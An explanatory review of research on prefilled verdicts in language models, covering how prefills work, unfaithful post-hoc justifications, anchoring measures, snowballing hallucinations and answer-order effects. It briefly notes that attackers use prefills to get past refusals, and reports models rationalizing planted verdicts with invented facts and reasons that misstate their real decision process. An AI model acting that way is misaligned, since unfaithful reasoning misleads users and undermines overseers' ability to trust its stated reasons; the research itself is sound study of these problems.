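# How forced conclusion prefixes shape the justifications language models give afterward

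## What it means to force a conclusion on a language model

A forced conclusion prefix is text that someone places at the start of a language model's answer and that states or implies a verdict. The model has to continue from there. If the prefix names a winner and ends with "because", the natural continuation is a justification for a choice the model did not make. Safety evaluators use these prefixes to put models in situations they would rarely reach on their own, and attackers use them to get past refusals. The prefixes also bear on the more general question of whether a model's stated reasons for an answer have anything to do with why it gave that answer.

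### One token at a time

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To write an answer, the surrounding software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. In the notation of Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the output $y$, and $y_{<t}$ is all of the output before that token. The probability of a whole answer of $|y|$ tokens is then a product:

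$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each factor depends on all the text before it, so a token can influence any later token but no earlier one.

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library for open models, explains how a program produces this sequence. The program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. A template then joins the messages and inserts control tokens, special symbols that mark where turns begin and end. These symbols are a convention that varies between models, even between two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. To get a reply, the program usually adds a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may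 extend the user's message instead. One tool in *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing models with hidden behaviors, deliberately supplies the marker for a user turn, and the same model then writes what a user might have asked.

A prefill uses the same mechanism. The software places the chosen text in the assistant's turn and leaves out the marker that would end it, so the model starts generating partway through the turn. The tool in *AuditBench* then returns the chosen text joined to the model's continuation, and the two read as a single answer unless someone marks where they meet.

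Call the imposed prefix $s$, with $k$ tokens. The model now supplies only what comes after it:

$$\pi_\theta(y_{>k} \mid x, s) = \prod_{t=k+1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, s, y_{k+1}, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The first $k$ factors, which measured how likely the model was to open this way, have dropped out. Suppose a model, left alone, opens with verdict A in 98 of 100 answers and with verdict B in the other two. If B is imposed, all 100 answers open with B. The remaining factors are the same function as before, so the model gives the next token the same probabilities as it would if it had drawn those $k$ tokens itself.

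A model's only evidence about its own earlier words is the transcript, and whoever controls the transcript can write those words. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells programmers that its interface is stateless by default, so they send the full conversation with each request, and that the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. Some services have begun to add checks. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if the programmer has edited an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a prefill. But the service performs these checks, and they don't give the model any memory of which words it wrote.

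A model can still infer, though not always correctly, that text came from another source. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found two kinds of clue. Models internally track how surprising the latest token was given their own previous predictions, and words from another source tend to be more surprising. Chat-trained models also tend to settle on a topic before their first output token. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is asked to think of a food, it already holds a plan at the token positions of the user's message, and a prefilled opening about haggis may conflict with that plan. When the researchers overwrote the plan to match the prefilled topic, the model stopped reporting a prefill.

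### Three ways to impose a conclusion

Prefilling is the most direct way to fix a verdict before the model gives its reasons, but an instruction or an output template can have a similar effect. The differences between these methods affect what readers can conclude from the justification.

| Form | Who chose the verdict | Where the verdict sits | Presented as the model's own words? |
|---|---|---|---|
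| Prefill | Someone other than the model | In the model's own turn, ahead of anything it writes | Yes, falsely |
| Answer-first format | The model | At the start of the model's turn, ahead of its reasons | Yes, correctly |
| Assigned stance | Someone other than the model | In the instructions | No |

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asks models to choose between indie games and blockbuster games, a low-stakes question with no correct answer. The question can illustrate three ways to put a conclusion before its justification. Claude Opus 4.5 picks indie games by default. To prefill the opposite verdict, an experimenter begins the model's answer with praise of blockbusters and stops mid-sentence for the model to continue. In an answer-first format, the user tells the model to give its pick in the first word and explain afterward. The model then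 chooses "indie" itself, but commits to that choice before writing any argument. To assign a stance, the user asks for the best case for blockbuster games, and the model argues for them without anyone presenting the position as its own.

Anthropic's documentation once included a forced conclusion as an example for programmers. In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favorite color and the prefilled text ends with "it would be green because", so the model has only the reasons left to write. Most of the guide covers more routine uses, such as starting the response with a brace so that the model outputs structured data.

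Prefills also differ in placement, and Wang and colleagues compared three. In the first, a begun answer, they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the reply that the user sees. In the second, begun reasoning, they planted unfinished text in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, so the model had to continue reasoning before it could answer. In the third, a fabricated earlier turn, they inserted a complete assistant message that the model never wrote, here one favoring blockbusters, followed by a user message asking for one final answer. This third case is a prefill only in a loose sense, because the model starts a new turn after a stated position instead of continuing an unfinished sentence.

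Some models keep their reasoning in a separate block. Hugging Face notes that prefilling the answer closes that block before generation starts, so the model cannot continue inside it. Prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open. Prefilling the answer therefore also prevents the model from using the block for reasoning that might have led to a different conclusion.

Only the prefix is forced. Under the formula, the model can still produce any continuation to which it gives some probability, including one that departs from the forced conclusion. Wang and colleagues print three examples, one for each placement, and in all three Claude Opus 4.5 returned to indie games.

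### What "post-hoc" can mean

Researchers often call a justification that follows a fixed verdict post-hoc, a term that combines several claims that can be true or false independently. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual reasoning traces, defines post-hoc reasoning as steps that a model constructs retroactively for a predetermined answer and that do not reflect its actual causal decision process. The first part of this definition concerns when the model produced the steps, and the second concerns what caused the answer.

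When a model gives its verdict before its reasons, the words stating those reasons cannot have influenced the verdict, because under the product formula each word depends only on the text before it. The reasons can still correctly identify what led to the verdict. For example, a model may open with "indie" because it favors creative risk, and then cite creative risk in its next sentence.

Reasoning can also be post hoc when it appears before the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use the term for cases where the model's answer is determined before the chain of thought. Reading the text alone can't show whether the reasons helped cause the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, offer a rough test of whether a single step mattered. If replacing the step with its logical negation leaves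 the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant. They also describe how a visible step can hide the real cause. For example, suppose a model is calculating the perimeter of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13, and the prompt contains a false hint that the sum is 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step and give that as its answer without mentioning the hint.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives reason to doubt that reasoning is unfaithful just because it is post-hoc. A common shortcut treats reasoning as both when a model gives the same answer with and without it. In the paper's experiments, unchanged answers occurred mostly on questions where the model already leaned strongly toward one answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where it leaned weakly. If unchanged answers were directly linked to unfaithful reasoning, the two should have occurred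 on the same questions.

Another question is whether the model would have argued the opposite just as readily. This comes closest to what people mean when they accuse someone of rationalizing, and answering it requires comparing cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) does this with pairs of opposed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". In one example, a model answers no to both and changes its arguments to fit. Patchy recall of facts could produce a similar pattern, but the paper reports that the biases are systematic and that models sometimes keep the same facts for one version of a question while altering them for the other. This makes rationalization the likelier explanation, though the paper does not fully explain the mechanism inside the model.

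A model asked for 7 times 8 may answer 56 at once and then explain that 7 times 7 is 49 and another 7 makes 56. Even if the explanation contributed nothing to the answer, it does not follow that the model would have defended 54 as easily.

When an experimenter starts a model's answer with a verdict, the model's later justification cannot have produced that verdict, because the verdict was there before the model wrote anything. The cause is less clear when the experimenter plants the start of the model's reasoning instead, since that text leans toward a verdict but the model's own further steps can still change the conclusion. Neither method alone shows how readily the model will defend whatever is placed in its turn, but experimenters can test this by planting first one verdict and then its opposite.

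### Faithful, plausible and true

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. Most of this research relies on that distinction. Their example is an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its predictions. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights don't show how it decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

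They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and some input will always expose a mismatch. Barez and colleagues set a more demanding standard for chains of thought. The steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must disclose every critical factor and follow sound standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues call these four conditions jointly necessary but then loosen the last one, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning. This concession is sensible, and it moves them somewhat closer to treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

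When an experimenter writes a verdict into the start of a model's answer, the faithful explanation for the verdict is that the experimenter put it there. An argument about production values or creative risk, however good, doesn't explain why the word "blockbuster" appears in the model's turn. Calling that justification unfaithful is correct but uninformative, because the experimenter set it up that way. Whether its claims are true, whether they support the verdict, and whether the model discloses that the verdict was not its own are separate questions.

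A post-hoc justification can be both true and useful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misdescribes how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can use it to check whether the diagnosis is sound. They add that it may also encourage too much trust and hide errors that would show up only in the actual computation. Cox and colleagues point out that having a settled answer can also help a model. If the model was confident and right at the start but makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, it does better to return to its original answer than to continue from the mistake.

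When a model's answer is settled in advance and wrong, the reasoning it gives can be faulty too. Cox and colleagues pushed the internal activations of small models toward incorrect answers and read the resulting reasoning. Some of it relied on invented premises, such as the statement that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the wrong answer about a sentence on sports. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. A reader can catch either fault by checking the facts and the logic, without knowing where the answer came from.

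## How a visible answer steers the reasons written after it

A model that has seen only a question $Q$ draws its reasons $R$ from the distribution $P(R \mid Q)$. With a forced conclusion prefix, the model also sees an answer $A$ that it has to support, so it draws its reasons from a different distribution, $P(R \mid Q, A)$. Comparing the two distributions can show how much the answer shaped the reasons, even when every premise is true and the logic holds.

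Much of the work on this comparison comes from people who train models. They have many questions with trusted answers but few with written-out reasoning, so they show a model both question and answer and have it write the reasoning, a method called reverse chain-of-thought generation. They then train a second model, the student, on this reasoning, which is drawn from $P(R \mid Q, A)$, but the student later has to work from $Q$ alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures of this mismatch, which it calls anchoring.

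### Three measures of anchoring

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's own vocabulary that turns up in the reasons. The sums run over content words $w$ that appear in the answer but not in the question:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\min(\text{tf}_R(w), \text{tf}_A(w))}{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\text{tf}_A(w)}$$

Here $\text{tf}_R(w)$ and $\text{tf}_A(w)$ count how often the word occurs in the reasons and in the answer, and $\text{idf}(w)$ gives rarer words more weight. The measure is easy to compute but can be misleading. If the question is whether indie games or blockbuster games are better and the answer is "blockbuster games", every word in the answer is also in the question. That leaves no words to count, so the score is zero however one-sided the reasons are.

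Trajectory anchoring looks at the writing process instead. It uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible. The measure is the average fall in entropy that comes from seeing the answer:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

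Both terms use the same text of the reasons, which a scoring model processes once with the answer visible and once without. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three tokens could come next. Without the answer, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. With the answer visible, the probabilities become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy drops to about 0.57 bits, so the answer has removed about 0.93 bits of uncertainty at this position. Doing this at every token takes a lot of compute, so Peng and colleagues sampled five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through each text.

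Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and asks how much the reasons give away about the answer. Let $\ell(A \mid C) = \frac{1}{|A|}\log_2 P(A \mid C)$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in context $C$. Its negative is the answer's surprisal per token. The measure is the share of that surprisal which the reasons remove, cut off at 0 and 1:

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}\right)$$

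Suppose the average log-probability is −4 given the question alone and −1 given both the question and the reasons. The reasons have removed 3 of the 4 bits, so the score is 0.75. Scores in the experiments were far lower, about 0.06 when the model only had to explain the answer. The answers were full-length chatbot responses, and reasons can give only limited help in predicting the exact wording of several paragraphs.

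The last two measures can give different results. To show this, Peng and colleagues built artificial "reasons" by copying the answer and replacing most of its content words with placeholders. A model given the answer can very easily predict each next token of such a text, so trajectory anchoring is high. But someone who has only the placeholder text can't recover much of the answer, so probabilistic anchoring is lower.

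A high score doesn't prove that the reasoning is faulty, because a sound derivation also makes its conclusion more predictable, and knowing where a proof ends makes its next line easier to guess. The scores are therefore most useful when compared with scores for reasons that the same model wrote without seeing the answer.

### Telling a model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues tested whether telling a model not to reveal the answer keeps the answer from steering its reasons. They took 10,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and paired each with a response that the larger model Qwen3-Max had revised over several rounds. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small open model, then wrote reasons leading to each response. In the first condition, the instructions only asked it to explain the response. In the second, they also repeatedly prohibited it from stating or hinting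 at the response. A third version added a threat of severe punishment for any leak. The anchoring analysis used 5,000 examples per method.

The table gives the scores on a common scale, where 0 is roughly the level of reasons written without the answer and 50 is roughly the middle of the four methods. The last row shows the remedy Peng and colleagues propose instead.

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
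|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told more harshly | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The ban slightly reduced word overlap with the answer, but it made the model's word choices depend more on the answer. Trajectory anchoring, measured in the original units as the average fall in entropy, rose by a tenth, from about 0.315 to 0.347, compared with only 0.023 for reasons written without the answer. Checking only for leaked words would therefore have suggested that the ban helped.

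Peng and colleagues explain this with an idea from the psychologist Daniel Wegner. People told not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which keeps the bear in mind. A model told to avoid an answer might likewise have to keep track of it. They predict signs of this inside the model, such as more attention from the reasoning tokens to the answer, but have not tested those predictions. The prohibition also changes the text that gets scored, and roundabout phrasing could be harder to predict without the answer even if the model isn't keeping track of it.

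The size of the effect is also in doubt. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, trajectory anchoring barely changed, rising from 49.6 to 50.8 with the ban and to 50.4 with the threat. An earlier version of the work used a different entropy measure that also seemed to show suppression backfiring, but the apparent increase mostly disappeared after the researchers recalibrated it. They later replaced the measure, partly because it responded to the length and formatting of the text. They also asked two other models to rate how answer-driven the reasons looked. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the suppressed reasons slightly higher than the plain ones (3.59 against 3.56), and GPT-5.4 rated them slightly lower (4.38 against 4.48). Telling a model to hide the answer does not seem to make its reasons independent of the answer, but the evidence that it makes them more dependent comes mainly from one small model.

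### Writing an outline first

The alternative in the table's last row is structural skeleton-guided reasoning. The model first writes an outline of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has a short description and a tag for the kind of operation (planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtracking, reflection or branching). The description should name the operation without its result, so "calculate the ratio" is acceptable and "calculate 0.5" is not. The model then follows the outline to write the full reasons, with the answer visible at both stages.

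Why might this help if the answer is never out of sight? The idea is to give the model something other than the answer to write toward. Peng and colleagues express the limits of the idea with mutual information, $I$, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. With $S$ for the outline (the "skeleton"),

$$I(R; A \mid Q) \le I(S; A \mid Q) + I(R; A \mid Q, S)$$

The first term on the right is the information about the answer that passes through the outline, which can be kept small. A choice among eight tags carries at most 3 bits, so the tags of a ten-step outline carry at most 30, though the descriptions and the number of steps can leak more. The second term is the information about the answer that enters while the model writes the reasons with the answer in view. The method does not bound this term, so whether total anchoring falls has to be tested by experiment. The evidence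 that it does is fairly good, since all three scores fell on both the 4B and the 8B model.

The reasons still followed the answer. When the researchers kept the question but swapped in a different answer, the content words of the reasons changed almost as much with an outline as without one (0.86 against 0.90, where higher means more sensitive to the swap). Some of that change would appear in any second draft, even with the same answer.

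Peng and colleagues tested whether students learned more from these reasons by training several models on 100,000 examples per method. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests in which another model grades the answers, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on plain explanations and 56.3 with outlines. It scored 59.5 with a distilled version, in which a larger model first learned the outline format and then wrote the training examples. That larger model had learned from reasoning by Qwen3-Max, so some of the extra gain may come from a better teacher. When the researchers had the model interleave the outline and reasons instead of finishing the outline first, the score dropped to 52.2, which suggests that planning ahead matters.

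The results in competition mathematics are much less encouraging. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American high-school contest. Its score fell to 33.3% after training on plain explanations, 40.0% with outlines and 44.2% with the distilled version. Peng and colleagues think that reasons written with the answer in view teach a confident, linear style that fails when the answer is unknown. They acknowledge that the training data had little mathematics at this level, which could by itself explain much of the drop.

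### Errors that snowball

In all of these experiments, someone other than the model supplied the answer, and it was usually a good one. A model can also create the same situation itself if it begins with a wrong verdict and then has to explain it. By the product formula, its own "no" affects later tokens just as an imposed one would.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied how ChatGPT and GPT-4 justify wrong answers they have already given. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4 answers that 9677 is not prime and supports this with the factorization 13 × 745. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. Asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. A number that isn't prime must have factors other than 1 and itself, so GPT-4's wrong answer led it to produce false ones.

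The experiment used three sets of 500 questions. One set asked whether prime numbers were prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none ever had. The third listed twelve one-way flights and asked whether a traveler could get from one city to another, which was always impossible. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks where a wrong answer would lead to a specific, checkable false claim. They also wanted questions that a model cannot solve while computing a single token, because the models nearly always answered immediately. ChatGPT's first token was "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, and GPT-4's was 96% of the time.

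ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong on average and GPT-4 83%, and every wrong verdict came with a justification. Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claim and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 had given John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked in the new session whether that was Hale's alma mater, it answered no and correctly gave Bowdoin College. On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers call these rejected claims snowballed hallucinations.

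The rates behind these averages vary widely. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors, so on the prime numbers it mostly couldn't recognize its errors, or at least didn't. GPT-4 rejected 93% of its false factors, but that figure may overstate how well it recognized its errors. Every number in the set was prime, so "no" was the right answer to every question about a proposed factor. A model that tended to answer "no" to questions about large numbers would have both denied that they were prime and passed the check.

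Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors, but the remaining ones followed the same pattern. GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes across the three sets, and in 55 of them it relied on a step that it rejected when asked separately. More random sampling made little difference.

### Consistency or lack of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to consistency. Models learn to continue text coherently, so after a wrong verdict they give a wrong reason that fits it. The rival explanation is that the model doesn't know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when uncertain because training and grading reward guesses over admissions of doubt. This explains why GPT-4 would open with a confident verdict on 9677 better than it explains why GPT-4 would then assert a factor that it rejected elsewhere.

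Later researchers have mostly changed the design rather than rerun it on newer models. *HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, reuses the senator questions but tells the model to answer yes or no first, which models in the original experiment usually did without being told to. The more informative tests place the same error in different parts of the conversation.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with 14 open models that do not reason before answering. He put an error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, with the same wording, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. Asked for 1 + 1, for example, a model whose turn already contained "The answer is 3" simply ended its turn, but it corrected the same statement when it came from the user. Tsui's measure, the blind spot, is

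$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 0.65. The average over the 14 models was 0.645. Because the errors are the same in both cases, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Position could still explain part of it, since the model starts a new turn when it answers a user but not when it continues its own text. The test also counts any failure to correct an error, including stopping, so it doesn't show that the model would invent support for it.

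Newer models did better when they could reason first. After a planted error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without a chain of thought and 89.4% of the time with one. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41%. In most of the non-reasoning models, adding "Wait" after the error restored much of the missing ability, which is further evidence that the knowledge was there.

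A chain of thought is less protective when the planted text is inside it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When asked to judge a passage of reasoning about an unrelated question, the larger models almost always recognized that it was unhelpful. But they often continued the same passage when it was placed at the start of their own reasoning, and in the worst condition accuracy fell by 92% of its original level. The researchers read 30 failures of the 70B model on short irrelevant openings. In 28 of them, the model followed the planted text. It usually re-examined its work at some point, but only to check details of the wrong problem.

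Tsui tested two of the same models, the 8B and the 70B, and found a small blind spot in most cases, so the difference in results probably comes from the planted text. Tsui planted mistakes in answers to the right question, while Yang and colleagues' most damaging passages replaced the question or worked all the way to a wrong result. For passages that reached a wrong result, lack of knowledge is again a possible explanation, because the models were also poor at spotting incorrect reasoning when asked about it directly.

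Errors that models make unprompted are harder to interpret. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long factual answers claim by claim, again from models running without a chain of thought. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8B model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The ratio rose even though larger models made fewer errors overall, with the error rate after a supported claim falling from 74% to 29%. Snowballing would produce this pattern, but so would patchy knowledge, because neighboring claims tend to concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti limited the comparison to answers with both supported and unsupported claims, which reduces the influence of patchy knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

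He also adjusted the next-token probabilities where the model disagreed sharply with a stronger one, steering it away from the most contested tokens. Later unsupported claims fell by 35 to 74%, which shows that later errors are not inevitable. The result is weaker evidence that consistency causes those errors, because the stronger model's knowledge helped to choose the tokens.

Errors also mislead models that never committed to them. *PHRBench* (2026) adds either a true or a false statement to the prompt of a science or coding question. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false statement. The largest drop was in GPT-5.2, from 61.6% to 44.7%. So when a model sticks to an earlier answer, part of the reason may be a more general tendency to build on whatever is in the context. Tsui's comparison suggests that the effect is stronger when the text is in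 the model's own turn.

Lack of knowledge probably explains more of a model's natural errors than the 2023 results suggest. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4 to 11%, compared with the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues reported. But Zhang and colleagues asked a pointed question about a single claim, while Tsui's models had to notice the problem themselves, so Tsui's figure is a lower bound on what the models knew.

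An experimenter can plant a verdict that the model would normally reject. If a model reliably gives the right answer when left alone but defends the wrong one after a forced opening, its defense is better explained by consistency with the earlier text than by a lack of knowledge. The strength of this effect depends on the model and on how much room it has to reconsider.

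## What changes when the verdict must come before the reasons

Many ordinary instructions, such as a request to lead with the conclusion or a data template whose first field is the answer, require a model to answer before it explains. The model still picks its own verdict, but the format can change both the verdict and the explanation.

### Why the order could matter

When the reasons come first, the model draws $R$ from $P(R \mid Q)$ and then draws its answer from $P(A \mid Q, R)$. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasons the model might have written:

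$$P_{\text{reasons first}}(A \mid Q) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid Q)\, P(A \mid Q, R)$$

When the verdict comes first, the model samples an answer $A$ from $P(A \mid Q)$ and then writes reasons $R$ from $P(R \mid Q, A)$. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, summing $P(R \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, R)$ over all possible reasons would give $P(A \mid Q)$, and the order would not affect how often each answer came up. Language models are not consistent in this way. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, and the text it has already written can store intermediate results. Asked for (12 + 30) × 7, a model that reasons first can write 42 and then multiply it by 7, while a model that answers first has to produce 294 without having written down the intermediate result.

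The order should therefore matter a great deal when an answer depends on several steps, and very little when the model can answer at once. Written reasons can also mislead, so answering first should help when they are less reliable than the model's immediate judgment.

Three studies swapped the order of the verdict and the reasons, then measured accuracy. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic problems. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) used fact-checking, and *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) had models pick the one true statement about an image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

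| Task | Model | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 91.8 |
| Arithmetic | LLaDA-8B | 57.3 | 69.0 |
| Fact-checking | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Fact-checking | Qwen3-8B | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Fact-checking | LLaDA-8B | 86.2 | 89.0 |
| Image statements | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| Image statements | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.8 | 85.8 |

For the multi-step arithmetic problems, Yu and colleagues scattered the values of three or four variables through a passage of about 1,000 tokens, and the model had to find them and put them into a formula. Qwen2.5-7B could do this nine times out of ten when it wrote its working first, so its 62-point drop came from the order, not a lack of ability.

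In the fact-checking task, models judged whether real-world claims were supported or refuted, with the relevant evidence in the prompt. They had little left to work out, and the order of verdict and reasons barely mattered. Scores differed by less than 3 points in either direction, which could easily be chance because the results come from single runs on a few hundred claims. Qwen3-8B also had its thinking mode on, so it could reason before writing either field. Llama 3.1 8B is the better test because it had no such mode, and it lost only 2.8 points.

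### Models that do not write from left to right

LLaDA, which appears twice in the table, is a masked diffusion model. It starts with a full-length answer in which every position is blank and fills the positions in over many steps. At each step it looks at the whole partly filled text $x_t$, on both sides of every blank, and predicts a token for each blank position. In the default method it keeps the prediction it is most confident in and leaves the rest for later. If $M_t$ is the set of blank positions, the position $i$ and token $v$ it fills next are

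$$(i^*, v^*) = \arg\max_{i \in M_t,\; v} \; p_\theta(x_i = v \mid x_t)$$

The answer can therefore appear at the top of the page even though the model filled it in last. An ordinary left-to-right model cannot do this, because it writes words in the order they appear on the page.

Yu and colleagues recorded which of 256 steps LLaDA had reached when it finished filling in its answer. It finished at about step 10 for the easiest formula, $X + Y + Z$, at step 63 for $(X + Y) \times Z$, and at step 203 for the hardest, $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$. The model was less confident about harder answers, so the method postponed them while the model filled in its working. This may explain why LLaDA lost only 12 points when the answer had to come first.

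LLaDA's ability to fill in the answer late is probably only part of why it loses less accuracy than Qwen when the answer must come first. When the researchers made LLaDA fill in its text strictly from left to right, it scored 64.0% with reasons first and 47.2% with the answer first. That drop is larger than without the restriction, but still far smaller than Qwen's. The two models were also trained differently, which may affect how well each can solve problems without written reasoning. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from the weights of a left-to-right model, fell between LLaDA and Qwen on a set of school mathematics problems. LLaDA also solved only one of the 109 hardest problems in the answer-first condition, even though it filled in those answers late.

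On fact-checking, LLaDA behaved very differently. Devasier found that it settled on a verdict within the first few steps even when the prompt asked for the justification first. In that case the layout of the finished answer is misleading, since a reader sees an argument leading to a conclusion when the conclusion was there almost from the start. The arithmetic results suggest that this is a response to easy questions and not a fixed habit of the model. (Researchers have looked for the same kind of early commitment inside left-to-right models, where it takes other methods to find.)

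Devasier then blocked LLaDA from filling in the verdict until it had written a set share of the justification. Waiting for the first quarter made no difference, because those tokens were mostly formatting punctuation. Accuracy fell steadily with longer delays, from 86.2% with no delay to 79.2% at half the justification and 71.9% at nine-tenths. The model often had the right verdict early on, then reversed it as errors accumulated in its justification. The justifications had room for only about 48 tokens, so this is weak evidence about longer reasoning.

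Devasier also tested forced conclusions by fixing a wrong verdict in place and letting LLaDA write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer. It defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic in 37% and with invented facts in 13%. Devasier reports a total of 56% for rationalization, which includes another 6% that fit neither description. One example used the true claim that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no dates, and LLaDA defended the verdict "false" by asserting that the real date was September 26.

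When Devasier put these justifications back into the context and had LLaDA choose a verdict again, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when the justifications were written by human annotators. So LLaDA does use reasons that come before the verdict, and bad ones can make it much less accurate.

### When reasoning first makes the answer worse

Putting the answer first helped most clearly on the image task. Hoque and Hossain showed each model a picture and three plausible statements about it, only one of which was true. The statements might differ only in whether a kitchen countertop was granite, quartz or marble. Moving the answer to the first line changed 39 of the 7B model's 500 predictions. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error, 8 made a correct answer wrong, and 2 replaced one wrong answer with another.

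If the new order had changed answers at random, it would have made more answers wrong than it corrected, since over 90% were already right. The 3B model showed the same pattern, with 44 answers corrected and 14 made wrong. Error rates also fell in InternVL2, a different model family, from 29.8% to 23.2% for the 2B version and from 9.8% to 8.4% for the 8B version. Hoque and Hossain think that describing a false statement in fluent detail can lead a model to accept it. That explanation fits the results, but they did not test whether the written reasons caused the errors.

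Part of the gain could also come from reasons-first outputs that ran out of space before giving an answer. This happened in 3.2% of InternVL2-8B's reasons-first outputs. Excluding them reduced its reasons-first error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%, but that is a fair share of the small gap between the two orders. The researchers had not saved the Qwen models' full outputs, so those can't be checked the same way.

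Answering first also let the models skip the reasons. Hoque and Hossain tried a version of the prompt that told the model to give its answer and then check color, shape and context. InternVL2-8B gave an answer with no reasons in 451 of 500 cases. A study of justifications written after a verdict therefore has to check that the model actually wrote them.

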